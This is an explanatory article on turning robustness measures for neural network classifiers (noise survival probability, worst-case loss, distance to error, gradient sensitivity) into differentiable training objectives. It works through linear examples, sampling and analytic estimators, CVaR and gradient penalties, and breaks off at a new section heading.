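# Differentiable robustness measures as training objectives for neural networks

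## What is a robustness measure, and why is it hard to train on one?

A robustness measure is a number that describes how well a neural network's output holds up when something disturbs its input. The disturbance may be random, like sensor noise in a camera, or an adversary may choose it to cause a mistake. Engineers mostly use these measures to test finished networks. Researchers have also tried to train networks to improve these measures directly. This requires a derivative, and most robustness measures in their natural form have no useful derivative.

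A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image, the input is a list of pixel values, and the classes might be "cat", "dog" and "truck". A neural network passes the input through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions to compute a score for each class, then outputs the class with the highest score. The multipliers and offsets in those layers are the network's weights. A network often has millions of weights, and training means finding good values for them.

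To do that, training needs a loss, a number that is small when the scores favour the correct class and large when they don't. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes it is called logistic loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, to shift all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input. The same pass can also compute the derivative with respect to the input, called the input gradient.

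The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

### Four kinds of measure

Any robustness measure is defined for a perturbation set, the set of input changes it covers. This set usually contains all changes up to a fixed size, called the radius. Size depends on the norm. The l2 norm is straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. For example, changing every value by 0.03 in an image with 3,072 pixel values gives a perturbation with l-infinity size 0.03 and l2 size about 1.7.

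Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argued for measuring the probability of failure because knowing only whether a failure exists does not show how fragile a network is. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, give the example of two inputs, one whose neighbourhood contains 99% correctly classified points and one whose neighbourhood contains 1%. Both fail a worst-case test, but random noise would rarely cause an error on the first and would nearly always cause one on the second. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead use the smallest bound that a network's squared error stays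 under with a given probability, such as 95%, when Gaussian noise is added to its inputs. They estimate this bound by sampling and treat the network as a black box, which suits testing but provides no gradient for training.

The worst-case loss is the largest loss that any change in the perturbation set can produce:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ \text{loss}(x+\delta)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\delta$ the change and $r$ the radius. The matching yes-or-no property, that the prediction stays correct for every change in the set, is adversarial robustness. Interest in it dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make accurate networks misclassify it. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and found that many of them also fooled networks with a different design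 or different training data.

The distance to the nearest error is the size of the smallest input change that makes the prediction wrong, so measuring it doesn't require fixing a radius. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) call this distance pointwise robustness. They summarize it by how often it falls below a threshold and by its average when it does.

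Finally, sensitivity is the size of the input gradient, or how fast the score or the loss changes as the input starts to move. It is the only one of the four that backpropagation computes directly.

### A linear model worked through

Suppose a two-class model's margin is a linear function of the input, $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights with l2 norm 4 and $b$ is an offset. At some input, the margin is 2.

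The margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to $w$, by 4 units per unit of distance. The boundary, where the margin reaches zero, is therefore at distance 2/4 = 0.5. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from this formula to estimate the same distance in deep networks.

If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to every input value, the margin becomes a Gaussian variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25 × 4 = 1. The prediction then stays the same with probability $\Phi(2)$, about 97.7%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In general, this probability is $\Phi(m / (\sigma \|w\|))$ for margin $m$ and noise standard deviation $\sigma$. Han and colleagues note this result before extending it to many classes.

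An l2 adversary with radius 0.25 can lower the margin by at most 0.25 × 4 = 1, from 2 to 1, which raises the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, from 0.127 to 0.313. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the l-infinity version, in which the adversary lowers the margin by the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can be much larger than the l2 norm. If $w$ consists of sixteen weights of 1, its l2 norm is still 4, but the absolute weights add up to 16, so the l-infinity distance to the boundary is only 2/16 = 0.125.

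For a given norm, then, one ratio settles whether the prediction survives: margin over weight norm. It gives the distance directly, it fixes the survival probability once the noise level is known, and an adversary succeeds when the radius reaches it. The size of a loss or a gradient is another matter, because both also depend on the overall scale of the weights. Doubling every weight and the offset changes no prediction anywhere, yet it moves several of the numbers:

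| Quantity | Margin 2, norm 4 | Weights doubled: margin 4, norm 8 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 distance to the nearest error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Survival under noise of standard deviation 0.25 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Logistic loss, undisturbed | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| Worst-case logistic loss, l2 radius 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| Size of the margin's input gradient | 4 | 8 |
| Size of the loss's input gradient | 0.48 | 0.14 |

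The doubled model is exactly as robust as the original, but it is twice as sensitive when measured by the gradient of the margin and less than a third as sensitive when measured by the gradient of the loss. We can therefore infer little about robustness from sensitivity unless we also know the margin.

The example also explains why networks withstand heavy noise but fail on tiny deliberate changes, which puzzled people early on. If the input has 3,072 values, as a small colour image does, noise of standard deviation 0.25 has a typical length of about 13.9. That is almost 28 times the distance to the boundary, yet the prediction stays the same 97.7% of the time, because only the noise's component along $w$ matters and nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to $w$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear models in $d$ dimensions,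 a change in a random direction must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ to cause an error.

### Where deep networks depart from the linear case

In a deep network the gradient varies across the input space, so there is no single weight norm to divide the margin by. For example, the margin might stay flat at 2 for the first 0.1 units around an input and then, in one direction, drop with a slope of 40. The gradient at that input is zero, which suggests perfect robustness, but the nearest error is 0.15 units away.

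In experiments, ordinary networks stray less from the linear picture than might be expected. Fawzi and colleagues showed that their $\sqrt{d}$ rule also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary curves gently enough, and their measurements on deep networks fit it well. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found the noise level that produces 1% errors for each test image. They then computed how far away the boundary of a linear model with that error rate would be, and compared this with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, but individual cases could be well off. For one photograph of a panda, noise sent 0.1% of the copies to the class "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class reached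 it at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024.

The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, and its errors lay further from the inputs than its performance under noise implied. Training appears to be one of the things that makes robustness measures diverge, so it matters which one a researcher optimises.

Raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement between robustness measures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 benchmark has a probabilistic robustness of 97.64% for random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, and an accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A linear model in 3,072 dimensions could produce much the same pair of numbers. The pair still shows that a network can score almost perfectly on one measure and fail completely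 on another.

### Three obstacles to training

Many of the measures people care about are counts, such as clean accuracy (the share of undisturbed test inputs classified correctly) and accuracy under attack. In the worked example, adding 0.001 to a weight moves the margin very slightly, but the prediction stays correct and the count doesn't change. The count's derivative is zero at every setting of the weights except those that put the margin at exactly zero, where the count jumps and has no derivative. This leaves gradient descent with no direction in which to move the weights. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that stochastic gradient descent fails entirely on this objective. It adds that minimising the number of errors is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst case.

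The usual remedy is a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that training optimises in place of the measure of interest. This works because the jump happens only at the last step, when the network picks the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the input, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) stresses, and for standard networks they also vary continuously with the weights. The logistic loss divided by log 2 is also never less than the error count, so reducing the loss towards zero reduces the errors towards zero too.

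A worst-case measure is hard to train on for a different reason, which is that the objective contains its own optimisation problem. A formula solves this problem for the linear model, but no such formula exists for a deep network, whose loss can have many separate peaks within the perturbation set. Training must therefore search for a bad perturbation for every example, and search again whenever the weights change, because the worst perturbation changes with them. Researchers usually search by taking gradient steps on the input (projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard version), and training on the perturbed inputs this finds is called adversarial training. The search can miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) points out. Computing the distance to the nearest error also requires a search, this time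 for a minimum. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation a hard problem and used an approximation.

Exact computation would remove the doubt, but it takes too long. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but each additional unit can double the number of patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Verification software has improved greatly since then, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a verifier that always reaches a definite answer must still split the problem into cases, exponentially many at worst. They add that graphics-card memory limits even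 the less demanding approximate methods. A hundred passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require five million verifications, each on a network that the next update changes. Training therefore has to use a bound on the worst case, and that bound may be loose.

Measuring probabilistic robustness does not require searching for a worst case, but it still takes a lot of computation. On small image networks, Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each input before a plain sampling estimate stabilized, and rare failures need far more. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) regard probabilistic robustness as generally intractable to compute directly and train on a lower bound instead.

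### Differentiable does not mean robust

Later methods get around all three obstacles in various ways, giving the measure, or a substitute for it, a usable derivative. But optimising either one doesn't necessarily make a network robust. In the linear example, doubling the weights cut the worst-case loss from 0.313 to 0.127 without making the model any more robust.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, find a deeper version of the problem in the adversary's half of the objective. Minimising an upper bound on the error count is sensible, but the adversary maximises it, which doesn't guarantee an error because the bound can be large where none occurs. Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can reach two outcomes. In the first, the correct class gets probability 0.11, another gets 0.09 and the remaining eight get 0.10 each,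 so the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51, which is an error with a cross-entropy of 0.71. An adversary that maximises the loss picks the first outcome, so the network trains on a perturbation that doesn't cause an error. Robey and colleagues propose that the adversary instead maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is also differentiable and is positive only when there is an error.

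The defender's half of the problem can also go wrong. According to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), minimising a worst-case surrogate loss does not in general recover the weights with the fewest worst-case errors, even for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, although it does in some special settings. A robustness test can also miss the same weaknesses that training missed. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned a digit-recognition network on adversarial examples from one search algorithm. The network appeared more robust when they measured it with that same algorithm, but not when they used a more accurate one.

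## Can robustness to random noise be differentiated?

A sampled estimate of probabilistic robustness is the share of noisy copies of an input that keep the correct prediction. Because this share comes from a count, its derivative in backpropagation is zero. The probability it estimates, however, is smooth. In the linear example, that probability equals $\Phi(2)$ and rises at a rate of 0.054 per unit of margin.

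Suppose we draw 10,000 noisy copies of the input and keep them fixed. Raising the model's offset by 0.01 adds about 0.00054 to the survival probability, so around five copies change from wrong to right. Raising it by a billionth almost certainly changes none of them. Backpropagation computes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is zero for every copy, so the average is zero however many copies we draw. We could instead change a weight by a finite amount and recount, but we would have to do this separately for every weight, and a network may have millions.

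### Averaging a smooth loss

The simplest remedy, called noise augmentation, is to average a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, over the noise. Because the noise doesn't depend on the weights, the derivative of the average loss equals the average of the derivatives, and even one draw per input gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the PRBench benchmark, Zhang and colleagues use "risk-based training" for methods that train on a statistic of the losses under sampled perturbations rather than perturbations found by an attack.

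The drawback is that the average loss differs from the survival probability. In the linear example, the logistic loss averaged over the noise is 0.183. Dividing by log 2 gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure probability, which is actually 2.3%. Doubling the weights also lowers the average loss, to 0.086, just as it lowered the worst-case loss.

A surrogate that drops more steeply at the boundary approximates the error count more closely, but fewer noise draws contribute to its gradient. If it changes appreciably only when the margin is within 0.1 of zero, about 1% of the draws in the example affect the gradient noticeably.

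*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* arrives at the averaged loss by a longer route. The lower bound that Zhang and colleagues train on involves the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One distribution describes the noise around the input, and the other is concentrated on inputs with a high loss. Once the terms are written out, most of them cancel, and the bound becomes

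$$\text{survival probability} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\text{average loss under the noise}}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest loss that any misclassified input can have. For cross-entropy, $\gamma$ is at least log 2, because the correct class can have a probability of at most one half when the prediction is wrong. With $\gamma$ held fixed, then, maximising the bound means minimising the same average loss as noise augmentation.

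They sample differently, drawing inputs from a distribution that favours high losses and changes with the network's weights. Differentiating through this distribution would be "notoriously unstable", so they take the gradient of the bound first and then reweight the samples, giving less weight to those with a high loss. They prove that with enough samples per image this recovers the ordinary gradient under noise.

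The practical algorithm, though, departs from the theory by using one sample per image and comparing the weights across images. This would drive the weights of hard images towards zero, so Zhang and colleagues shrink the exponent in the weights, suggesting a factor of 0.001. A sample with a loss of 5 then counts 99.5% as much as one with a loss of 0, which makes the method very close to plain adversarial training with an unusual attack. In their ablation on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale from 67.12% to 63.98% for one network but barely changed it for another (59.78% to 59.83%). Weights this close to uniform seem unlikely to explain the three-point difference in the first network.

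Sampling is also inefficient when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million draws with plain sampling. Webb and colleagues reduce this number with multi-level splitting, which uses the network's scores as well as its final prediction. The method keeps the noisy inputs that come closest to an error, makes random variations of them, and repeats until some are misclassified. If a tenth of the inputs pass each stage, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. The steps that keep or discard inputs have no useful derivative with respect to the weights, so this method too can measure robustness but can't serve directly as a training objective. Webb and colleagues suggest, though, that the failures it finds could be used as training examples.

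### Score-function gradients

It is possible to estimate the derivative of the true survival probability from the count itself. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, survey methods for differentiating an average with respect to the parameters of the distribution being sampled. One of them, the score-function estimator, never differentiates the quantity being averaged, so that quantity can be a yes-or-no outcome or come from a black box. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ added to an input $x$, it gives

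$$\nabla_x P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct at } x+\varepsilon\}\ \varepsilon\big]$$

We average the noise vectors that left the prediction correct. If they point mostly one way, moving the input in that direction makes the prediction more robust to noise.

This is a derivative with respect to the input, since the input is the centre of the noise distribution. Training requires the derivative with respect to the weights, and the noise distribution doesn't depend on them. One solution is to add noise to the weights too, which changes the objective to an average over nearby networks.

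The bigger problem is variance. In the linear example, shifting the offset has the same effect as shifting the noise, so the estimator applies directly, with an expected value of 0.054. A single draw has a standard deviation of 0.93, about 17 times that value, and reducing the error to 10% takes around 30,000 draws. Scoring each failure as −1 instead of each success as +1 leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the number of draws to about 4,400. The gradient of the averaged logistic loss reaches the same relative accuracy with about 64. Mohamed and colleagues stress that low-variance gradients allow larger steps and therefore faster training, while an unbiased gradient guarantees convergence. Here the score function gives an unbiased but very noisy gradient of the right objective. The logistic loss has a much less noisy gradient, but it is a substitute for that objective.

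### A formula for the survival probability

For a linear model with two classes, $\Phi(m/(\sigma\|w\|))$ gives the robustness to Gaussian noise without sampling. Han and colleagues extend this formula to many classes and then to deep networks.

With more than two classes there is a boundary between the predicted class $t$ and each other class $i$, where the score difference $g_i(x) = f_t(x) - f_i(x)$ reaches zero. For a linear model, each boundary has its own standardized distance,

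$$z_i = \frac{g_i(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g_i(x)\|}$$

and the noise stays on the right side of that boundary with probability $\Phi(z_i)$. The prediction survives only if the noise stays on the right side of all of them. Adding up the separate failure probabilities would count some noise draws twice, because one draw can cross several boundaries. How often this happens depends on the angles between the boundaries. With three classes and both distances equal to 2, the survival probability is 95.5% if the boundaries are at right angles and 97.7% if they face the same way.

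The multivariate normal distribution function accounts for this exactly. It gives the probability that several correlated Gaussian variables all stay below their own thresholds. Han and colleagues prove that for a linear model with $C$ classes

$$P(\text{prediction survives}) = \Phi_R(z_1, \ldots, z_{C-1})$$

where the correlation matrix $R$ contains the cosines of the angles between the boundary gradients.

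A deep network isn't linear, so the Taylor and MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimators replace it with a linear approximation around the input. The Taylor estimator uses the scores and gradients at the input. The MMSE estimator averages the score differences and their gradients over a few noisy copies of the input, which gives the linear function that best fits the network across the noisy neighbourhood.

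One obstacle to training remains. The multivariate normal function has no closed form, so software computes it by sampling, and Han and colleagues say that it makes the estimators non-differentiable. The function itself is smooth as long as $R$ is not degenerate. What gets in the way is the numerical routine. They replace it with what they call a multivariate sigmoid:

$$\Phi_R(z_1,\ldots,z_{C-1}) \approx \frac{1}{1+\sum_i e^{-z_i}}$$

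To derive this, they treat the boundaries as perpendicular, which turns the function into a product of separate $\Phi(z_i)$. They then swap each $\Phi$ for a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and drop the cross terms, which are small when the $z_i$ are large. In practice the boundaries are far from perpendicular, but the reported approximation error is low for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a noise level of 0.05.

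The formula is less accurate at moderate distances. In the two-class example, it gives 88.1%, but the exact answer is 97.7%. Multiplying $z$ by 1.702, a standard correction when approximating $\Phi$ with a sigmoid, gives 96.8%.

The multivariate sigmoid of the raw score differences is the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into class probabilities. The negative logarithm of Han and colleagues' estimate is therefore the usual cross-entropy training loss, except that each score difference is first divided by the noise level and its own gradient norm. Because of this division, doubling the weights of the linear model no longer changes the loss. The softmax without the division was the least accurate of the estimators they tested, since its value is the same at every noise level.

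### How accurate and how fast the estimators are

Han and colleagues derive error bounds for boundaries that are quadratic functions of the input, $g_i(x) = x^\top A_i x + u_i^\top x + c_i$, with curvature matrices $A_i$ that have no negative eigenvalues. The bound for the Taylor estimator is

$$k\,\sigma^{C-1}\prod_{i\ne t}\frac{\lambda_{\max}(A_i)}{\|u_i\|}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $k$ depends on the problem. For the MMSE estimator, the numerator is the largest eigenvalue minus the mean eigenvalue, so the bound is smaller. With two classes the message is straightforward: the error grows with the noise and with how sharply the boundary curves relative to its slope.

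With more classes, the product can't be right. If one boundary is perfectly flat, its factor is zero and so is the whole bound, even if another boundary curves sharply and the estimate for it is wrong. The proof appears to treat an error at any one boundary as an error at all of them at once. The experiments are better evidence. In them, both estimators closely match a 10,000-draw reference at low noise and drift from it as the noise grows, with MMSE slightly more accurate.

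The estimators are also more accurate for more robust networks. Han and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 models with increasingly strong penalties on the input gradient, and the MMSE estimate stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for the models with stronger penalties. They attribute this to robust training making a network more nearly linear around its inputs. This is encouraging for training because the approximation might improve as the network becomes more robust.

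They timed the estimators on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18:

| Estimator | Noisy copies per image | CPU time | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min 11 s | 19 min 56 s |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | 2 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s |

On the GPU, the Taylor estimator is about 600 times faster than sampling, and MMSE is about 200 times faster. Sampling would take almost 14 days to make one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But MMSE used 500 noisy copies per image in the accuracy comparison, so the 6-second version of MMSE isn't quite the one that produced the best estimates.

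### Training on the formula

Han and colleagues list training with their estimator as future work, and nobody appears to have published a network trained on it. Training would take more computation than one would expect from the timings, because the formula contains the input gradient of every score difference, and differentiating it with respect to the weights requires backpropagating through the computation of those gradients.

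The training objective can be the average survival probability or the average of its logarithm. The derivative of $\Phi(z)$ is 0.054 at $z = 2$, but only about 0.0000015 at $z = -5$, so a network that maximised the average probability would get almost no signal from the inputs it misclassifies most badly, and there are many of those early in training. Taking the logarithm solves this, because the derivative of $\log\Phi(z)$ at $-5$ is about 5.2. However, this derivative keeps growing as $z$ falls, so a mislabelled image could have a very large effect on the weights. The logarithm of a sigmoid has a derivative that never exceeds 1, which is an advantage of the multivariate sigmoid.

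Plain sampling can't estimate the logarithm here. At $z = -5$, only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million lands on the correct side, so a sample of practical size would nearly always estimate the probability as zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) come closest to an actual test in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*. They linearise the network in the same way to calculate how Gaussian noise on the input affects the scores. They then compute the probability that the correct class still scores higher than each wrong class. When the noise is of equal size on every input value, this probability is exactly $\Phi(z_i)$. They average a separate loss for each wrong class, which avoids the multivariate normal function needed to compute the probability that the correct class beats all the others at once.

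On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, their networks were substantially more accurate under heavy Gaussian noise than networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The best version also kept 85% accuracy against PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16/255, compared with 14% for ordinary training. Petersen and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever it ran into a zero gradient, which guards against a network looking robust only because the attack had no gradient to follow. They say the method is still weaker than adversarial training.

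It is unclear how much of this carries over to harder problems. The robustness experiments compared the method with ordinary training and an older propagation method, but not with noise augmentation, the obvious alternative that needs little extra compute. The version that did best on MNIST tracks the correlations between scores, and the CIFAR-10 robustness results cover only versions that ignore them. Training time may be the reason, since an epoch of CIFAR-10 training on a ResNet-18 took 9.85 seconds normally and 251 seconds with correlations.

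The formula implies another risk of training on a linearisation, though these experiments don't show whether it occurs. Where the margin is flat at the input, as in the earlier example, the Taylor estimate is 100% however the margin changes further away. A network could therefore raise its score without becoming more robust, by making the margin flat only at the training points. The MMSE estimator should be less vulnerable because it also uses noisy copies of the input.

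### An earlier shortcut: propagating the mean

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, had already trained on a formula for Gaussian noise, though a cruder one. Their objective adds a second term to the ordinary loss, namely the loss of the network's average output under noise. To compute that average they use a known result for ReLU units. If the input to a unit is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its average output is

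$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\varphi(\mu/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. A unit with $\mu = -1$ and $s = 1$, for example, outputs 0 without noise but 0.083 on average with it.

The calculation starts with the first layer, which is linear, so the mean and standard deviation at each of its units follow directly from the weights and the noise level. The formula above then gives the average output of each ReLU. Finally, the rest of the network processes these averages as if they were ordinary values, which assumes that it is linear nearby. The calculation adds about one forward pass and needs no noisy images.

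The loss of the average output isn't the average loss. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy it is never larger, as Alfadly and colleagues point out, so training pushes down a lower bound on the average loss, which could itself stay high. In the linear example, zero-mean noise doesn't change the model's average output, so the extra term equals the undisturbed loss of 0.127 and contains no information about noise. Any effect the regulariser has on a deep network comes from the shifted averages after the first layer of ReLUs. Petersen and colleagues make the opposite simplification. They leave the average at its noise-free value and track the spread, which determines how often noise crosses a boundary.

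The reported results were still good. Alfadly and colleagues compared their regulariser with noise augmentation that added 2 to 21 noisy copies of each training image, and considered only networks with clean accuracy close to the baseline. With LeNet, a small early image network, the regulariser matched augmentation with 21 copies on MNIST and gave twice the robustness of the best augmented network on CIFAR-10. With the larger AlexNet, it improved robustness by 15% on CIFAR-10 and around 25% on CIFAR-100.

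These comparisons somewhat favour the regulariser. For LeNet, the search covered seven strengths and nine noise levels for the regulariser, but only four amounts and five noise levels for augmentation, and the comparison used the most robust network from each. The regulariser's noise levels went up to a standard deviation of 20 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise that strong would make any image unrecognisable, so at such settings the extra term probably acts as a general constraint on the first layer rather than as a model of real noise. The test also checked whether noise changed the network's prediction, regardless of whether that prediction was correct.

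### Quantiles and CVaR

All these objectives concern either an average loss or the probability of an error. The error bound that Levene and Harris use is a different kind of measure:

$$\min \theta \quad\text{such that}\quad P(\text{error under noise} \le \theta) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This is a quantile of the network's mean squared error. They computed it for five small networks with $\alpha$ set to 0.05. With noise on every numeric input, measured in units of each input's standard deviation, the bound reached twice the noise-free error at a noise level of 0.15 for MNIST and 0.30 for a breast cancer data set. For a heart disease data set, it had not quite doubled at a noise level of 1. It doubled soonest, at 0.055, for a network that predicts cancer death rates from the calendar year. That network still comes first in their overall ranking, which compares only the shapes of the error curves and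 ignores how high they rise.

Levene and Harris don't train on this measure, so the following is an untested inference from general facts about quantiles. A quantile of a smooth loss has a derivative. Suppose we draw ten noisy copies of an input, with sorted losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 4.0. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is the eighth loss, 0.8, because eight of the ten losses are no larger. The bound's derivative with respect to the weights is the derivative of that single loss, which backpropagation can compute.

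However, the gradient would be poor. It comes from only one of the ten draws, and a slightly different set of draws would put another copy in eighth place, perhaps with a very different gradient. It also doesn't depend on losses above the bound. If the worst loss rose from 4 to 40, the quantile would still be 0.8, so training would not penalize the increase.

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of perturbations, avoids much of this. Here it is the average of the two largest losses, 2.75. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that it can be written as a minimisation over a single threshold $t$:

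$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - t,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

where $L$ is the loss under a random perturbation. At $t = 0.8$, the two largest losses exceed the threshold by 0.7 and 3.2. Averaged over all ten draws, that is 0.39, and dividing by 0.2 gives 1.95, so the total is 0.8 + 1.95 = 2.75. A threshold of 0.5 gives 2.9 and a threshold of 2 gives 3, both worse. The quantile is always among the best thresholds, so the minimisation finds it along the way.

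Gradient descent can adjust $t$ and the weights together, with no sorting. At the best threshold, the gradient for the weights is the average gradient of the two worst losses, which make up the whole tail. Raising the worst loss to 40 would raise CVaR to 20.75. CVaR is never smaller than the quantile, so reducing CVaR reduces an upper bound on the measure that Levene and Harris use.

Applying CVaR to each input separately would make sense for training. Levene and Harris take the quantile of the error over a whole data set, where each input gets its own noise. With 1,000 images, most of the randomness cancels out, so the 95% bound should lie close to the average error.

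Applied to each input separately, the idea is close to an existing one for classification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts an input as robust if at most a fraction $\rho$ of random perturbations cause an error, which is a condition on a quantile of the error indicator. It also requires that any such definition come with a practical training algorithm, and minimizing the CVaR of a smooth loss is a natural candidate. Researchers have trained classifiers this way, but Zhang and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* that the resulting networks perform poorly against worst-case attacks. The method also needs more draws as $\alpha$ gets smaller. At $\alpha = 0.05$, only one of twenty noisy copies of an input falls in the tail, and a gradient based on that one copy is as unreliable as one based on the quantile.

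## Can a network be trained to react less to changes in its input?

Researchers can train a network to react less to changes in its input by adding the size of the input gradient to the training loss as a penalty. Backpropagation computes this gradient directly, so the penalty doesn't require the many noisy copies of each training input that noise-based objectives such as CVaR need. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) traces the idea to Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun, who penalised the squared norm of the loss's input gradient in 1991. Drucker and LeCun wanted better accuracy on new data. More than twenty years later, researchers proposed such penalties as a defence against adversarial attacks.

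A penalty can apply to the gradient of the loss or to the gradients of the class scores. The score gradients form the Jacobian, a table with a row for each class and a column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which that class's score changes with that input value. Hoffman and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared entries, which is the squared Frobenius norm.

The two penalties respond differently to larger weights. In the linear example, doubling the weights lowered the size of the loss's gradient from 0.48 to 0.14, so training can reduce a penalty on that gradient just by making the network more confident. The same doubling multiplies the squared Jacobian by four. A Jacobian penalty therefore limits the scale of the scores while the ordinary loss increases the margin. For a linear model, the Jacobian penalty is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on squared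 weights, which favours wide margins.

### Random noise as a penalty

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. A second-order Taylor expansion then describes the loss $L$ near the input. The first-order terms average to zero, since the noise is as likely to raise an input value as to lower it. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\varepsilon)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

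so noise augmentation amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the curvature of the loss. In the linear example with $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula gives 0.127 + 0.052 = 0.179, and the exact average is 0.183.

For squared error, $L = \tfrac12 (y-t)^2$ with output $y$ and target $t$, the curvature is

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2} = \|\nabla y\|^2 + (y-t)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}$$

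The squared gradient is the kind of penalty we want, but the term with $y-t$ can be negative without limit, so minimising the sum directly could make the network's output curve sharply wherever it is wrong. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this term vanishes, to leading order, at the minimum, because the output there equals the average target for each input and the errors average to zero. So for small noise, training with noise and training with a squared-gradient penalty lead to the same network.

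Bishop derives a similar penalty for cross-entropy. With two classes, the penalty is $p(1-p)\|\nabla m\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $m$ is the margin. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so inputs that the network classifies confidently add little to the penalty.

The expansion is accurate only if the noise is small compared with the distance over which the loss's curvature changes. In the doubled linear model, the same noise gives the margin a standard deviation of 2, and the formula predicts 0.053 when the exact average is 0.086. Bishop's simplification assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target, and it holds only at the minimum, not earlier in training. ReLU units cause a different error. The unit in the earlier example had an average output of 0.083 under noise, but the expansion predicts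 0 because all the unit's derivatives are zero at its noise-free input.

### An adversary as a penalty

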